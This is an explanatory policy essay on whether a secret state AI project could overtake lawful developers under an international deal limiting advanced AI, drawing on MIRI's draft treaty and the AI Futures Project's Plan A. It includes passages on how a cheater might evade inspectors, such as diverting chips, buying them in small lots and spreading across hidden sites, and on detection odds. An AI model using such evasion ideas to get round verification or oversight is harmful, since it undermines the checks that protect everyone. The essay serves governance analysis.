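# Could a secret AI project keep pace if a deal also slowed everyone else?

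## Why the covert project's relative speed matters

A restraint deal is an agreement between states, chiefly the United States and China, to halt, cap or slow the development of the most capable AI. So far such deals exist only as proposals. Most of the people who draft them want more time because they fear that companies racing one another will build superintelligence, AI that beats the best humans at every kind of mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. An obvious worry is that a government could cheat by signing the deal and opening its known data centres to inspectors while running a covert project, a state-backed effort, hidden from the other parties, to develop AI beyond the deal's limits.

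A secret AI project could gain on lawful developers under a deal that slows them, even if secrecy slows the project too. A project that must conceal its people, purchases, buildings and results loses part of the speed it would otherwise have, and that lost share is its secrecy penalty. In an open race, a project moving at a quarter of the normal pace would fall further behind every year. Under a deal, lawful developers may advance only as far as the terms permit, and the declared frontier (the most capable AI that lawful, inspected developers may build) could stay put for years. The same project would then be moving faster than they are. The common reassurance that hidden research is slow is therefore of little use to a negotiator without an estimate of how slow everyone else will be.

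### What drives AI progress and what a deal could limit

Developers make AI more capable with more computing power, better methods, better data, and the researchers who find the methods and prepare the data.

Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in two ways. They usually state a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. They state the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100e. It also puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

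Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts improvements in data quality and training technique as algorithmic progress. Effective compute, a common measure of AI progress, is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so ten times the chips or methods ten times as efficient would each raise it tenfold. But this measure is easiest to apply to catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress, meaning gains that produce a capability nobody has had before, may run at a different rate.

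Progress in methods also depends on compute, because researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a forecasting model in which investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The strength of this link matters a good deal for a covert project with few chips, because the stronger it is, the more the shortage would slow the project's work on algorithms.

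Chips are the easiest of these inputs to police because they are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and only a handful of companies design or make them. Methods are harder to police because they are information, and a researcher who leaves a company still knows them. A deal could forbid some kinds of research, or it could instead make companies publish everything so that all parties can see what the others are doing. The two proposals at the centre of the debate differ on this choice.

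### A halt and a managed ascent

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques as a threat to human survival. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

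The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26, five hundred times the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limit should err on the low side because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system needs. According to the same post, people could keep using models trained before the deal took effect, whatever their size, and could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The declared frontier would therefore stay roughly where it was when the deal was signed, rather than drop to what a 10^24 FLOP training run can produce.

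Any cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and MIRI estimates they would need to run continuously for 730 days to reach the 10^24 limit.

The draft also restricts research, a part that Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about. They defend it on the assumption that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, which shrinks the cluster that inspectors have to find at the same rate. After five years, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the monitoring threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself. To catch forbidden research, inspectors would hold monitored runs to a whitelist of algorithms from before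 the deal and treat anything newer as evidence of a violation. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects inside member countries as one of two main threats to the arrangement, along with countries that never join.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, proposes something looser. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what its authors think should happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the nonprofit's announcement.

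In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario, gives the plainest account of how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and gather them in licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. He and his co-authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent for a covert project.

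*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country declares its compute and the world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private, partly because a covert project could copy published weights and use them for its own research. A capability ceiling limits what anyone may build, and the two governments raise it together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts and spend the following years making AI safe.

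All this building creates an overhang, meaning compute or known methods that a deal leaves in place but forbids using for more capable AI, and that someone could use at once if the deal failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a race that restarted after such a deal might have ten or even a hundred times the compute it would otherwise have had. Plan A addresses this by arranging for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal breaks down.

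The risk of a covert project is one of Plan A's reasons for continuing AI development at all. Alexander lists hidden chips among the dangers of going too slowly, and reports the team's calculation that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI faster and faster) and a commanding advantage. A deal that slows AI development for longer than that would give the covert project time to finish. *Additional Research for Plan A* calls the calculation a best guess and says that many on the team had different intuitions.

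Under MIRI's draft, a covert project would face a frontier that doesn't move, but it would have to do its own research, with little lawful work to borrow from. Under Plan A, the frontier keeps moving, but the project could read everyone's papers. In an example from *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, meaning AI that goes on learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits all over the world quickly notice and start arguing about what to do, and a covert laboratory would notice the results too.

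### How hiding slows a project

Inspectors and intelligence services look for the things a large AI project needs. Scher and colleagues propose searching for chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. A covert project has to plan around each of these methods. It might buy chips in small lots through intermediaries, or divert them before the deal begins. A building that draws as much electricity as a city would be very hard to hide, so the project may have to spread its machines across smaller sites, where they are harder to use for one large run.

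Staffing a secret project would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough that a rival's intelligence service could monitor many of them. Their draft has inspectors interview researchers and offers protection to whistleblowers. A secret project could reduce the risk of leaks by recruiting only people it trusts, but it would then lose much of the available talent.

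Limited access to AI labour is a newer handicap for a covert project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo reported that AIs write almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are starting to train them to do the rest of the research process. A covert project would want the same help. But a member of the Plan A team, in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expects it to have great difficulty secretly using the best lawful models for research, because monitors would be watching what those models do. The project would have to run its own models on chips that it also needs for experiments and training.

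These are good reasons to expect a secrecy penalty, but they don't establish how large it would be. Secrecy might reduce a project's speed by a third or by nine-tenths.

### The arithmetic

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty alone cannot determine whether a covert project keeps pace. Suppose that without a deal, effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold every year. A covert project, slowed by secrecy and a shortage of chips, advances at a quarter of that speed, so its effective compute grows tenfold every four years. Both start at the same level.

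With no deal, the frontier advances by four factors of ten in four years and the covert project by one, leaving the project a thousandfold behind. If a deal freezes the frontier, the project is tenfold ahead after the same four years. If a deal slows the frontier to a quarter of its old speed, the two are still level after four years, and would be after forty. The project advances at the same speed in all three cases, so the differences come only from the frontier's pace.

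Assuming a level start favors the covert project, though. Suppose the project has hidden a hundredth of the compute that the leading developers had when the deal began. With the same methods and training time, its new models get a hundredth of the effective compute. If the project's effective compute grows tenfold every four years, it needs eight years under a complete freeze to match the old frontier, and another four to get ten times ahead of it.

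| Yearly gain of the declared frontier, in factors of ten (invented) | Level start, after 4 years | A hundredth of the compute, after 4 years | A hundredth of the compute, after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deal) | 3 behind | 5 behind | 8 behind |
| 0.25 (deal slows the frontier) | level | 2 behind | 2 behind |
| 0 (deal freezes the frontier) | 1 ahead | 1 behind | level |

If the covert project gains *c* factors of ten a year, the declared frontier gains *d*, and the covert project starts *h* factors of ten behind, then its lead after *t* years is (*c* − *d*) × *t* − *h*, which is negative while it is behind. It draws level after *h* ÷ (*c* − *d*) years if *c* is larger than *d*, and otherwise never. The wait lengthens sharply as the gap between the two speeds narrows. In the example, it is eight years if the frontier stands still, about thirteen if the deal allows the frontier 0.1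 factors of ten a year, and forty if it allows 0.2.

A covert project can only partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A run that lasts ten times as long on the same chips uses ten times the compute. At the rate MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would still need about a thousand years for a run the size of Grok 4's. A larger hidden cluster would be much faster, but if one run occupied it for years, the project couldn't use those chips to test new methods, and the methods used in the run would become outdated before it ended.

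The assumed pace of one factor of ten a year is a little under the recent trend. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold, for a combined yearly gain of fifteen times, or about 1.2 factors of ten. The covert project's quarter speed is more of a guess. It amounts to a gain of about 1.8 times a year. A project that cannot add to its hidden chips would have to get all of that from better methods, so it would need to improve them at roughly half the recent rate with a small fraction of the usual compute.

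The rule also treats the covert project's speed as fixed whatever the deal does to everyone else, which is surely wrong. In the summary of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo observes that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If a covert project relies partly on other people's discoveries, a freeze that stops those discoveries lowers *c* along with *d*. A deal that publishes all research may raise both.

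Replacing the invented numbers with real ones first requires an estimate of how much compute a state could hide, since that sets the starting handicap for anything it trains. A project that kept a copy of a pre-deal model could reduce or avoid that handicap, because it would start at the old frontier and only have to improve on it. Its speed from then on would depend mostly on how fast algorithms progress when there are few chips to test them on. Negotiators choose how fast the deal lets the declared frontier advance. The remaining unknown is how large a lead would matter. Being ahead by a factor of ten might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, or it might bring only a somewhat better research assistant that has to be kept secret.

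## The view that a slow covert project would still pull ahead

Some critics of a restraint deal accept that secrecy slows research and expect the cheat to come out ahead anyway. Their reasoning has two premises:

1. Secrecy costs a covert project speed, but it doesn't stop all progress.
2. The deal holds lawful developers at or near a fixed level of capability.

If both are true, any progress the covert project makes and keeps moves it towards the fixed level and eventually past it, and its lead will be larger the better everyone else keeps the deal. In the arithmetic above, cutting the frontier's yearly gain by 0.1 factors of ten helps the covert project as much as raising its own by 0.1.

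One of Plan A's authors has granted much of this for the case of a full halt. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with many existing chips, so that a race couldn't restart quickly if the deal failed. The author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but said that a covert project with 100,000 hidden GPUs (the processors used for AI), which wouldn't gain much strategic advantage under Plan A, might gain one under a full halt. The author imagined that in 2040, talks on restarting AI development are dragging on and a covert project has made "an OOM or two of algorithmic progress since 2030" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The project is then a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence probably follows a few years later. The author didn't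 think the outcome was obvious either way.

One or two factors of ten in a decade means that methods improve by 26 to 58 percent a year, which is much slower than the current rate, which MIRI assumes is threefold a year. Measured in factors of ten, the imagined project moves at between a fifth and two-fifths of the normal speed. That could be enough to pull ahead if everyone else stood still.

### Ten years for one year of work

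The Plan A scenario includes a branch in which a Chinese covert project moves far more slowly than a lawful one. In July 2026, a reader told the authors it was baffling that the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. As the reader understood the scenario, the project would reach AI better than the top human experts only in 2043, and superintelligence in about 2044. Yet the pause takes full effect in 2030, and the reader found superintelligence arriving in 2031 in the branch where countries race.

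The reader thought Plan A's publication rule made this harder to explain, since the covert project could see nearly every new method. The project also seemed to start with AI below the level of top experts, even though lawful companies would by then have made AI at that level commonplace. The reader suggested that the project should only have to "finish the last mile". The authors replied that a hidden project would have far too little compute to match the pace of an open race.

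A project that took fourteen years to do the last year of work in a race to superintelligence would be moving at about 7 percent of the race's speed. That last year would be unusually fast, because AIs would be doing much of the research on a huge stock of chips. If it contained as much progress as three years at today's pace, the project would be working at about a fifth of today's pace, which is believable for a project short of chips.

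So the forecast isn't absurd, but it is less reassuring than it looks. On these dates the covert project does reach superintelligence, and it loses only because Plan A has the lawful side get there in 2040. If the lawful side had halted instead, a project that finished in 2044 would be first. (It might finish later than that, with less published research to copy.)

The reader also doubted that China would accept a deal that kept it a year behind the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. One critic in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that America will insist on staying ahead, in which case there may be no deal both would sign. Mowshowitz answers that agreements have often looked impossible for reasons like this until governments had enough cause to make them.

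If the two countries agree, the terms will probably let the one behind catch up. A commenter gave the example of a cap at the level of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Chinese developers could lawfully build an equivalent but would have to stop there. America's lead, which might have protected it against a hidden Chinese project, would be gone before anyone cheated. The hidden project's starting handicap in the calculation would therefore be smaller, and smaller still if the state kept copies of its best models.

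### Why a frightened government might still cheat

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that fear of AI would not stop states from cheating on a deal. In models with two players, the commenter said, each state gains power over the other by building AI somewhat more capable than would be best for the two of them together. If they think AI is very dangerous, they will "set the treaty capability cap lower, and still defect on it". The commenter was replying to someone who had argued that if the United States and China were alarmed enough to dismantle the chip industry, probably neither would want to run a covert project.

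Suppose that one more step in capability is worth *b* to the state that takes it, plus *a* for the edge it gives over a rival. The step also adds a risk that reduces each state's payoff by *r*. One state's edge is the other's loss, so the edge cancels out for the pair, and the best joint cap is where *b* = 2*r*. For one state acting alone, the next step is worth *b* + *a* − *r*, which equals *r* + *a* at the cap. This is positive however large the risk is, so although greater fear lowers the cap, a state still gains by going slightly past it.

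This simple version leaves out the consequences of being caught. MIRI's proposed penalties range from sanctions to the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure, and a large enough chance of those would outweigh *r* + *a*. Governments may also comply for other reasons. The commenter's opponent answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when they would gain by cheating.

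More importantly, the model explains only a limited breach. A state acting alone would stop where *b* + *a* = *r*, and a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own people, would stop well short of building it. So the incentive argument is a good reason to expect some cheating but a much weaker reason to expect a secret rush to build superintelligence. A lot depends on how convinced the governments are, and another participant in the discussion pointed out that signing a deal takes less conviction than refusing to run a superintelligence while knowing that the other side could secretly run one.

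Fear that the other side will cheat can also have the effect that ambition has in the model. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that its rival is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require trust. But if a slow covert project can win, even a small one on the other side would be a serious threat, so a government would need a great deal of confidence before it stopped.

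### Security writers who expect the cheat to win

In the argument so far, either state could be the one that cheats. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that in practice it would be China. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published the paper. Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts and agencies to enforce a treaty against American companies, and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. They think China has a further reason to want a deal because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them: "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

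That sentence makes the relative-pace argument and names who would cheat. It adds the claim that the United States couldn't cheat in response because its own institutions would stop it. Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control as historical support. They conclude that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to AI technology and go as fast as it can.

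Their case depends heavily on China's intentions and on their belief that proprietary AI models make effective verification impossible. They don't estimate how fast a hidden project would move or how many chips it would have. Their fears are also in some tension with their remedy, because if export restrictions can keep advanced chips from China, similar restrictions could keep them from a Chinese covert project under a deal. They might reply that a deal would still slow American companies in the meantime. That is true, but a project so short of chips might not be able to take advantage of the delay.

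Some warnings that sound similar are about a different policy. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objects to a unilateral halt and recalls that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on why states might want a pause, quotes an AEI writer, Pethokoukis, as a typical opponent who says a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If America stopped alone, China would have no need to hide its work and would face no secrecy penalty. Its advantage would therefore be a poor guide to what a hidden project could gain under inspection.

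Daley (2026), who wants limits on AI that governments can verify, treats this view more carefully in *Proving the Negative*. Daley concedes that a large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive, and that the leading country would then have little incentive to accept monitoring. But Daley also warns about how opponents of an agreement use doubt. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, experts knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. The argument that a slow covert project would still pull ahead can be used the same way, because someone can always imagine a covert project that makes a little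 progress.

### What a halted world wouldn't know

Dodge and Hochberg think arms control makes it harder for lawful researchers to tell what a hidden project might achieve. That would make imagined projects harder to dismiss. In their reading of the Cold War, treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, while an adversary willing to cheat kept learning.

For AI, inspectors would not know how much capability a given number of chips can produce. Suppose they find 1,000 undeclared chips ten years into a halt. If the project's methods had become 10 or 100 times as efficient, as in the Plan A author's picture of 2040, those chips would have the effective compute of 10,000 or 100,000 chips running the methods the inspectors know. They might dismiss the find as minor, or bomb something harmless because they couldn't rule out that it was dangerous.

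As a possible remedy, a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team has discussed having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they expect a covert project to have, to see how far it gets. The researcher has mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it sounds like proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times like hiring people to attack your own computer systems to find the weaknesses. If international supervision could make developing superintelligence safe, the researcher says, there would be little need for a halt in the first place. But being completely in the dark also sounds bad, especially as the years pass and the uncertainty grows. The researcher takes no firm position and would leave the matter to negotiators.

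A shadow project would address the relative-pace argument, because someone on the lawful side would be advancing at roughly the same speed as the covert project. But it would be hard to decide how large to make it. The same researcher guesses that anywhere from 10,000 to 500,000 H100e might escape monitoring. Given that fiftyfold range, the authorities would have to choose between a shadow project too small to be informative and one large enough to be dangerous. If the shadow project failed, that would be weak evidence that a covert one would fail too, because the covert team might have better ideas. If it succeeded, others would have a strong incentive to steal its methods.

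### Enough progress, enough time, and no discovery

The argument is valid, but a covert project might take a very long time to pull ahead. If its methods improve by 5 percent a year, it needs 47 years to improve them tenfold, plus any time needed to make up a starting handicap. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though they warn that advances in AI or in how developers build it could make the treaty less effective.

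A covert project would also have to keep progressing as its chips wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most GPUs break after about five years. The MIRI researcher also expects hidden chips to wear out but knows of no good estimate of how quickly. If half of a project's chips failed every five years and it couldn't replace them, its methods would have to improve by about 15 percent a year just to keep its effective compute from falling. A sudden breakthrough could change this. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked what if a covert project found a new, brain-like design for AI. The reply was that big jumps that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them.

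A slow covert project needs a deal that lasts, which is also what supporters of a long halt want. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. At the speed pictured for 2040 in Plan A, two years would improve a covert project's methods by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.5.

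A slower project is also more likely to be discovered before it finishes, even if every lawful developer has stopped. The commenter who worried least about covert projects put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70 percent, without giving a period. If the chance were 70 percent over ten years, with the same risk every year, a project would have a 62 percent chance of staying hidden for four years, 30 percent for ten, and 9 percent for twenty. Plan A is more confident of detection, and expects lie detectors and better verification technology to rule out a covert project by 2040. It also considers it very likely, though less certain, that inspectors would find a project of the size it assumes without those tools.

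Discovery helps only if it comes early enough and somebody acts on it. Daley points out that if monitors detect a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they learn of it too late to be warned. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. The commenter on Plan A expects a stronger response to an AI violation, because governments that had already blown up their own chip-making machines would be very likely to bomb a covert project once they found it. Even a project that finished its model in secret might reveal itself by using it, since building robots and drone armies would be conspicuous in a world with little advanced computing.

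## The view that a covert project would have too little computing power

The AI Futures Project and MIRI want different deals, but they respond to the worry about a slow covert project in much the same way. Both argue that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that a project with few chips would do research so slowly that inspectors would have many years to find it. The argument depends on how many chips a state could hide from inspectors and how much research those chips would support.

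### What a state could divert before the deal

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects considers a scenario in which China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. In that case, the team is 80 percent confident that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

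In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader who quoted the supplement gave the median as 1.5 million. But in the branch where China runs a covert project, the AI Futures Project assumes that the covert project has only about 500,000.

One author told the reader that the 1.5 million, an estimate of what China could divert, is "before accounting for detection". Inspectors and spies would then have years to look for what was diverted. The project in the story has 500,000 to work with.

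Allowing for detection could explain a gap of that size, but the smaller number might then be misleading. Suppose inspectors had a two-in-three chance of finding a stock of 1.5 million H100e. The project would be left with 500,000 on average, but in practice it would have either 1.5 million or nothing. The smaller number is therefore suitable for estimating how fast an undiscovered project could go only if inspectors are likely to find part of a stock and miss the rest.

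According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would fail to trace 1.5 percent of existing chips, which is a separate figure from the two above. That share of the scenario's total would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the interval. Some of those chips would presumably be broken or belong to people unconnected to a government project.

### From a share of compute to a research speed

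About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, so a project with 500,000 has one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. It would be less than two hundred times slower, because progress falls by a smaller factor than compute does.

The team's working estimate is that a developer with a tenth of the compute progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The derivation is in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It goes roughly like this:

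1. A developer uses its research compute for experiments, for running AI models that do research, and for training. A tenfold cut reduces all of these tenfold.
2. Capability depends on a stock of effective compute that builds up over time. Each FLOP of training adds to the stock according to how efficient the developer's methods are when it spends that FLOP. The developer keeps the models it has already trained, but later improvements in method don't upgrade the old training.
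3. Just after the cut, the developer is adding to its stock at a tenth of the old rate, so progress is ten times slower.
4. Progress then partly recovers. Methods keep improving, which makes each new FLOP worth more, and the stock's growth rate climbs until it matches the growth rate of efficiency.
5. Efficiency itself now grows more slowly, because the developer can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers.
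6. To reach any given capability, the developer has to lean more on good methods and less on compute. It therefore runs sooner into the point where further improvements are hard to find.

Suppose compute falls by a factor *k*, and this reduces research effort by a smaller factor *r*. Suppose also that the effort needed for the next one percent of efficiency rises with the power *b* of the efficiency already reached. At the same capability, the slowed developer's methods have to be *k* ÷ *N* times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, where *N* is the slowdown. So:

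*N* = *r* × (*k* ÷ *N*)^*b*, which gives *N* = (*r* × *k*^*b*)^(1 ÷ (1 + *b*))

The slowdown equals *r* if improvements never get harder to find (*b* is zero) and approaches *k* if they get harder very quickly. Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project's modellers estimate that *r* is about 2.5 for a tenfold change in experiment compute. With that value, a sixfold slowdown corresponds to a *b* of about 1.7.

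The second step matters because two simpler calculations get the slowdown wrong. Treating a tenfold cut in compute as the loss of nine-tenths of all past training overestimates the damage, since the developer still has its models. Applying every new method to all past training gives a slowdown of only about half. That is too low, because a developer has to use compute to benefit from a new method.

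The model simplifies AI progress into one endless training run. In practice, developers sometimes have to start again from scratch, which is much harder with few chips, so the real slowdown may be somewhat larger. The formula also assumes that research effort responds to compute the same way across the whole tenfold range, which may not be true of today's research. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of questions for others to work on, says that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving now.

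The sixfold figure compares two developers whose compute has stopped growing, one with ten times as much as the other. In a race, compute also grows. The modellers separately estimated what happens if that growth stops, using Kokotajlo's values for the uncertain quantities. In their default case, AI that can automate coding arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, automated coding is delayed to 2039, and superintelligence takes more than five years after that. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, automated coding is delayed by about a year, to March 2031, and superintelligence follows four years later.

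A late deal therefore slows a covert project much less than an early deal does. One of Plan A's authors says that covert projects are far more worrying if the deal begins once AI has automated coding. This author thinks that starting a year before that point, as the scenario does, is very good, and that starting even earlier is better.

### Where the decade comes from

A covert project would be competing with a leading company, so the relevant comparison is with that company's compute rather than the whole world's. Suppose the leading company in 2029 has a fifth of all research compute (an invented share), or 20 million H100e. If every tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a hundredfold cut slows it 36-fold.

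| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of the company's compute | Slowdown, central estimate | Slowdown, using 3.5 and 8 per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1/100 | 36 times | 12 to 64 times |
| 500,000 | 1/40 | 18 times | 7 to 28 times |
| 1.5 million | 1/13 | 7.5 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 2.8 million | 1/7 | 4.6 times | 3 to 6 times |

In the scenario's race, superintelligence is about a year away when the pause takes full effect in 2030. At these speeds, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 18 years to do that year's work. The 18-year estimate isn't the team's own, but it is close to the 14 years that a reader found in the scenario. A shortage of chips alone could therefore delay a project by more than a decade.

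A project with 1.5 million H100e would need only seven or eight years. It would finish in 2037 or 2038, before Plan A's lawful developers reach superintelligence in 2040. So the claim that a covert project needs over a decade depends heavily on which of the two stocks the project has.

The table leaves out several things that would slow the project further. The racing company would have added chips during that last year, while the hidden stock would be wearing out. If half the chips failed every five years, 500,000 would become 125,000 after ten, and by the same rule the project would then be moving at about a third of its original speed. However, published research or a stolen model would help it. The AI Futures Project says that the deal in its scenario is a recommendation but that the effects it depicts are predictions, so it is reasonable to check the covert project's pace in this way.

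Plan A gives a reason to expect the project to fall further behind in chips over time. It holds back algorithmic progress but lets lawful compute grow, because new methods spread to a covert project and new chips don't. A stock that was 0.25 percent of the world's compute in 2029 would be a smaller share every year. This helps the lawful side stay ahead, but it doesn't slow the covert project in absolute terms.

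Larsen writes that the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and calls the effect of compute cuts on research speed central to judging any policy that relies on controlling compute. If a tenfold cut in compute actually slows research by a factor of 3.5, the project with 500,000 H100e needs seven years instead of 18, which leaves no margin in Plan A's schedule.

### MIRI's guess about chips

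MIRI has no comparable model, but a member of its Technical Governance Team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents would escape monitoring. The researcher thinks the number would probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict.

MIRI's guess is far lower than the AI Futures Project's range of 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, mostly because the two estimates are for different dates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. MIRI's guess would be 0.05 to 2.3 percent of that. The AI Futures Project's percentages, applied to the same total, would give 22,000 to 310,000 H100e, which is within MIRI's range. The AI Futures Project's scenario has nine times as many chips in the world by 2029, so the same percentages give nine times as many hidden chips.

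MIRI's researcher expects a cheat to have trouble replacing hidden chips as they wear out. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. With so few suppliers to watch, inspectors could account for practically every new chip. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this, as the researcher acknowledges, because a Chinese cheat wouldn't have to smuggle anything out of a Chinese factory.

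A chip shortage that delays a covert project by 18 years is more than enough for Plan A, which ends after about ten years, but may not be enough for a halt that lasts decades. Further searches would help. The researcher expects that leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everyone will keep demanding more intrusive checks until they are satisfied, and will threaten force against a state that refuses.

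### The 500 people who matter most

A covert project also needs researchers, and MIRI puts more weight on them than the AI Futures Project does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical. A member of MIRI's team guesses that if the top 500 stopped doing frontier research, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps 33 percent of its current rate, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate.

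If the guess is right, people are a weaker constraint than chips. Losing the best 500 researchers would slow progress threefold, while having a fortieth of a leading company's compute would slow it eighteenfold. But the guess applies to a world where thousands of other researchers carry on as before, and a covert project would probably lack most of them too. The handicap would be smaller if the state put some of the 500 to work on its secret project, which it could do.

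The AI Futures Project's modellers think that having a hundred times as many people writing code would only about double research effort. This is compatible with MIRI's view, since the modellers also say that the quality of researchers matters much more than their number. Both groups could be right if a few hundred people do most of the important thinking while everyone else waits for experiments to finish.

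MIRI's researcher suggests placing American and Chinese auditors in companies that used to do frontier research, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. People would also notice if leading scientists vanished from public life. But this works only while AI research depends on human experts, and the researcher says a main reason to make the deal soon is that AIs may take over that work.

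### What chip smuggling shows

No such deal exists, so the estimates of hidden compute are guesses. The closest test is China's success in getting chips that the United States has tried to keep from it since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all AI compute in China and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time.

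Epoch AI blended two calculations to reach this estimate. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e left legitimate channels or went missing. Epoch AI's central assumption is that these reports cover a quarter of the smuggling, though it allows for 10 to 80 percent. After discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, this gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling the chips inside China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. It gives about 700,000 H100e.

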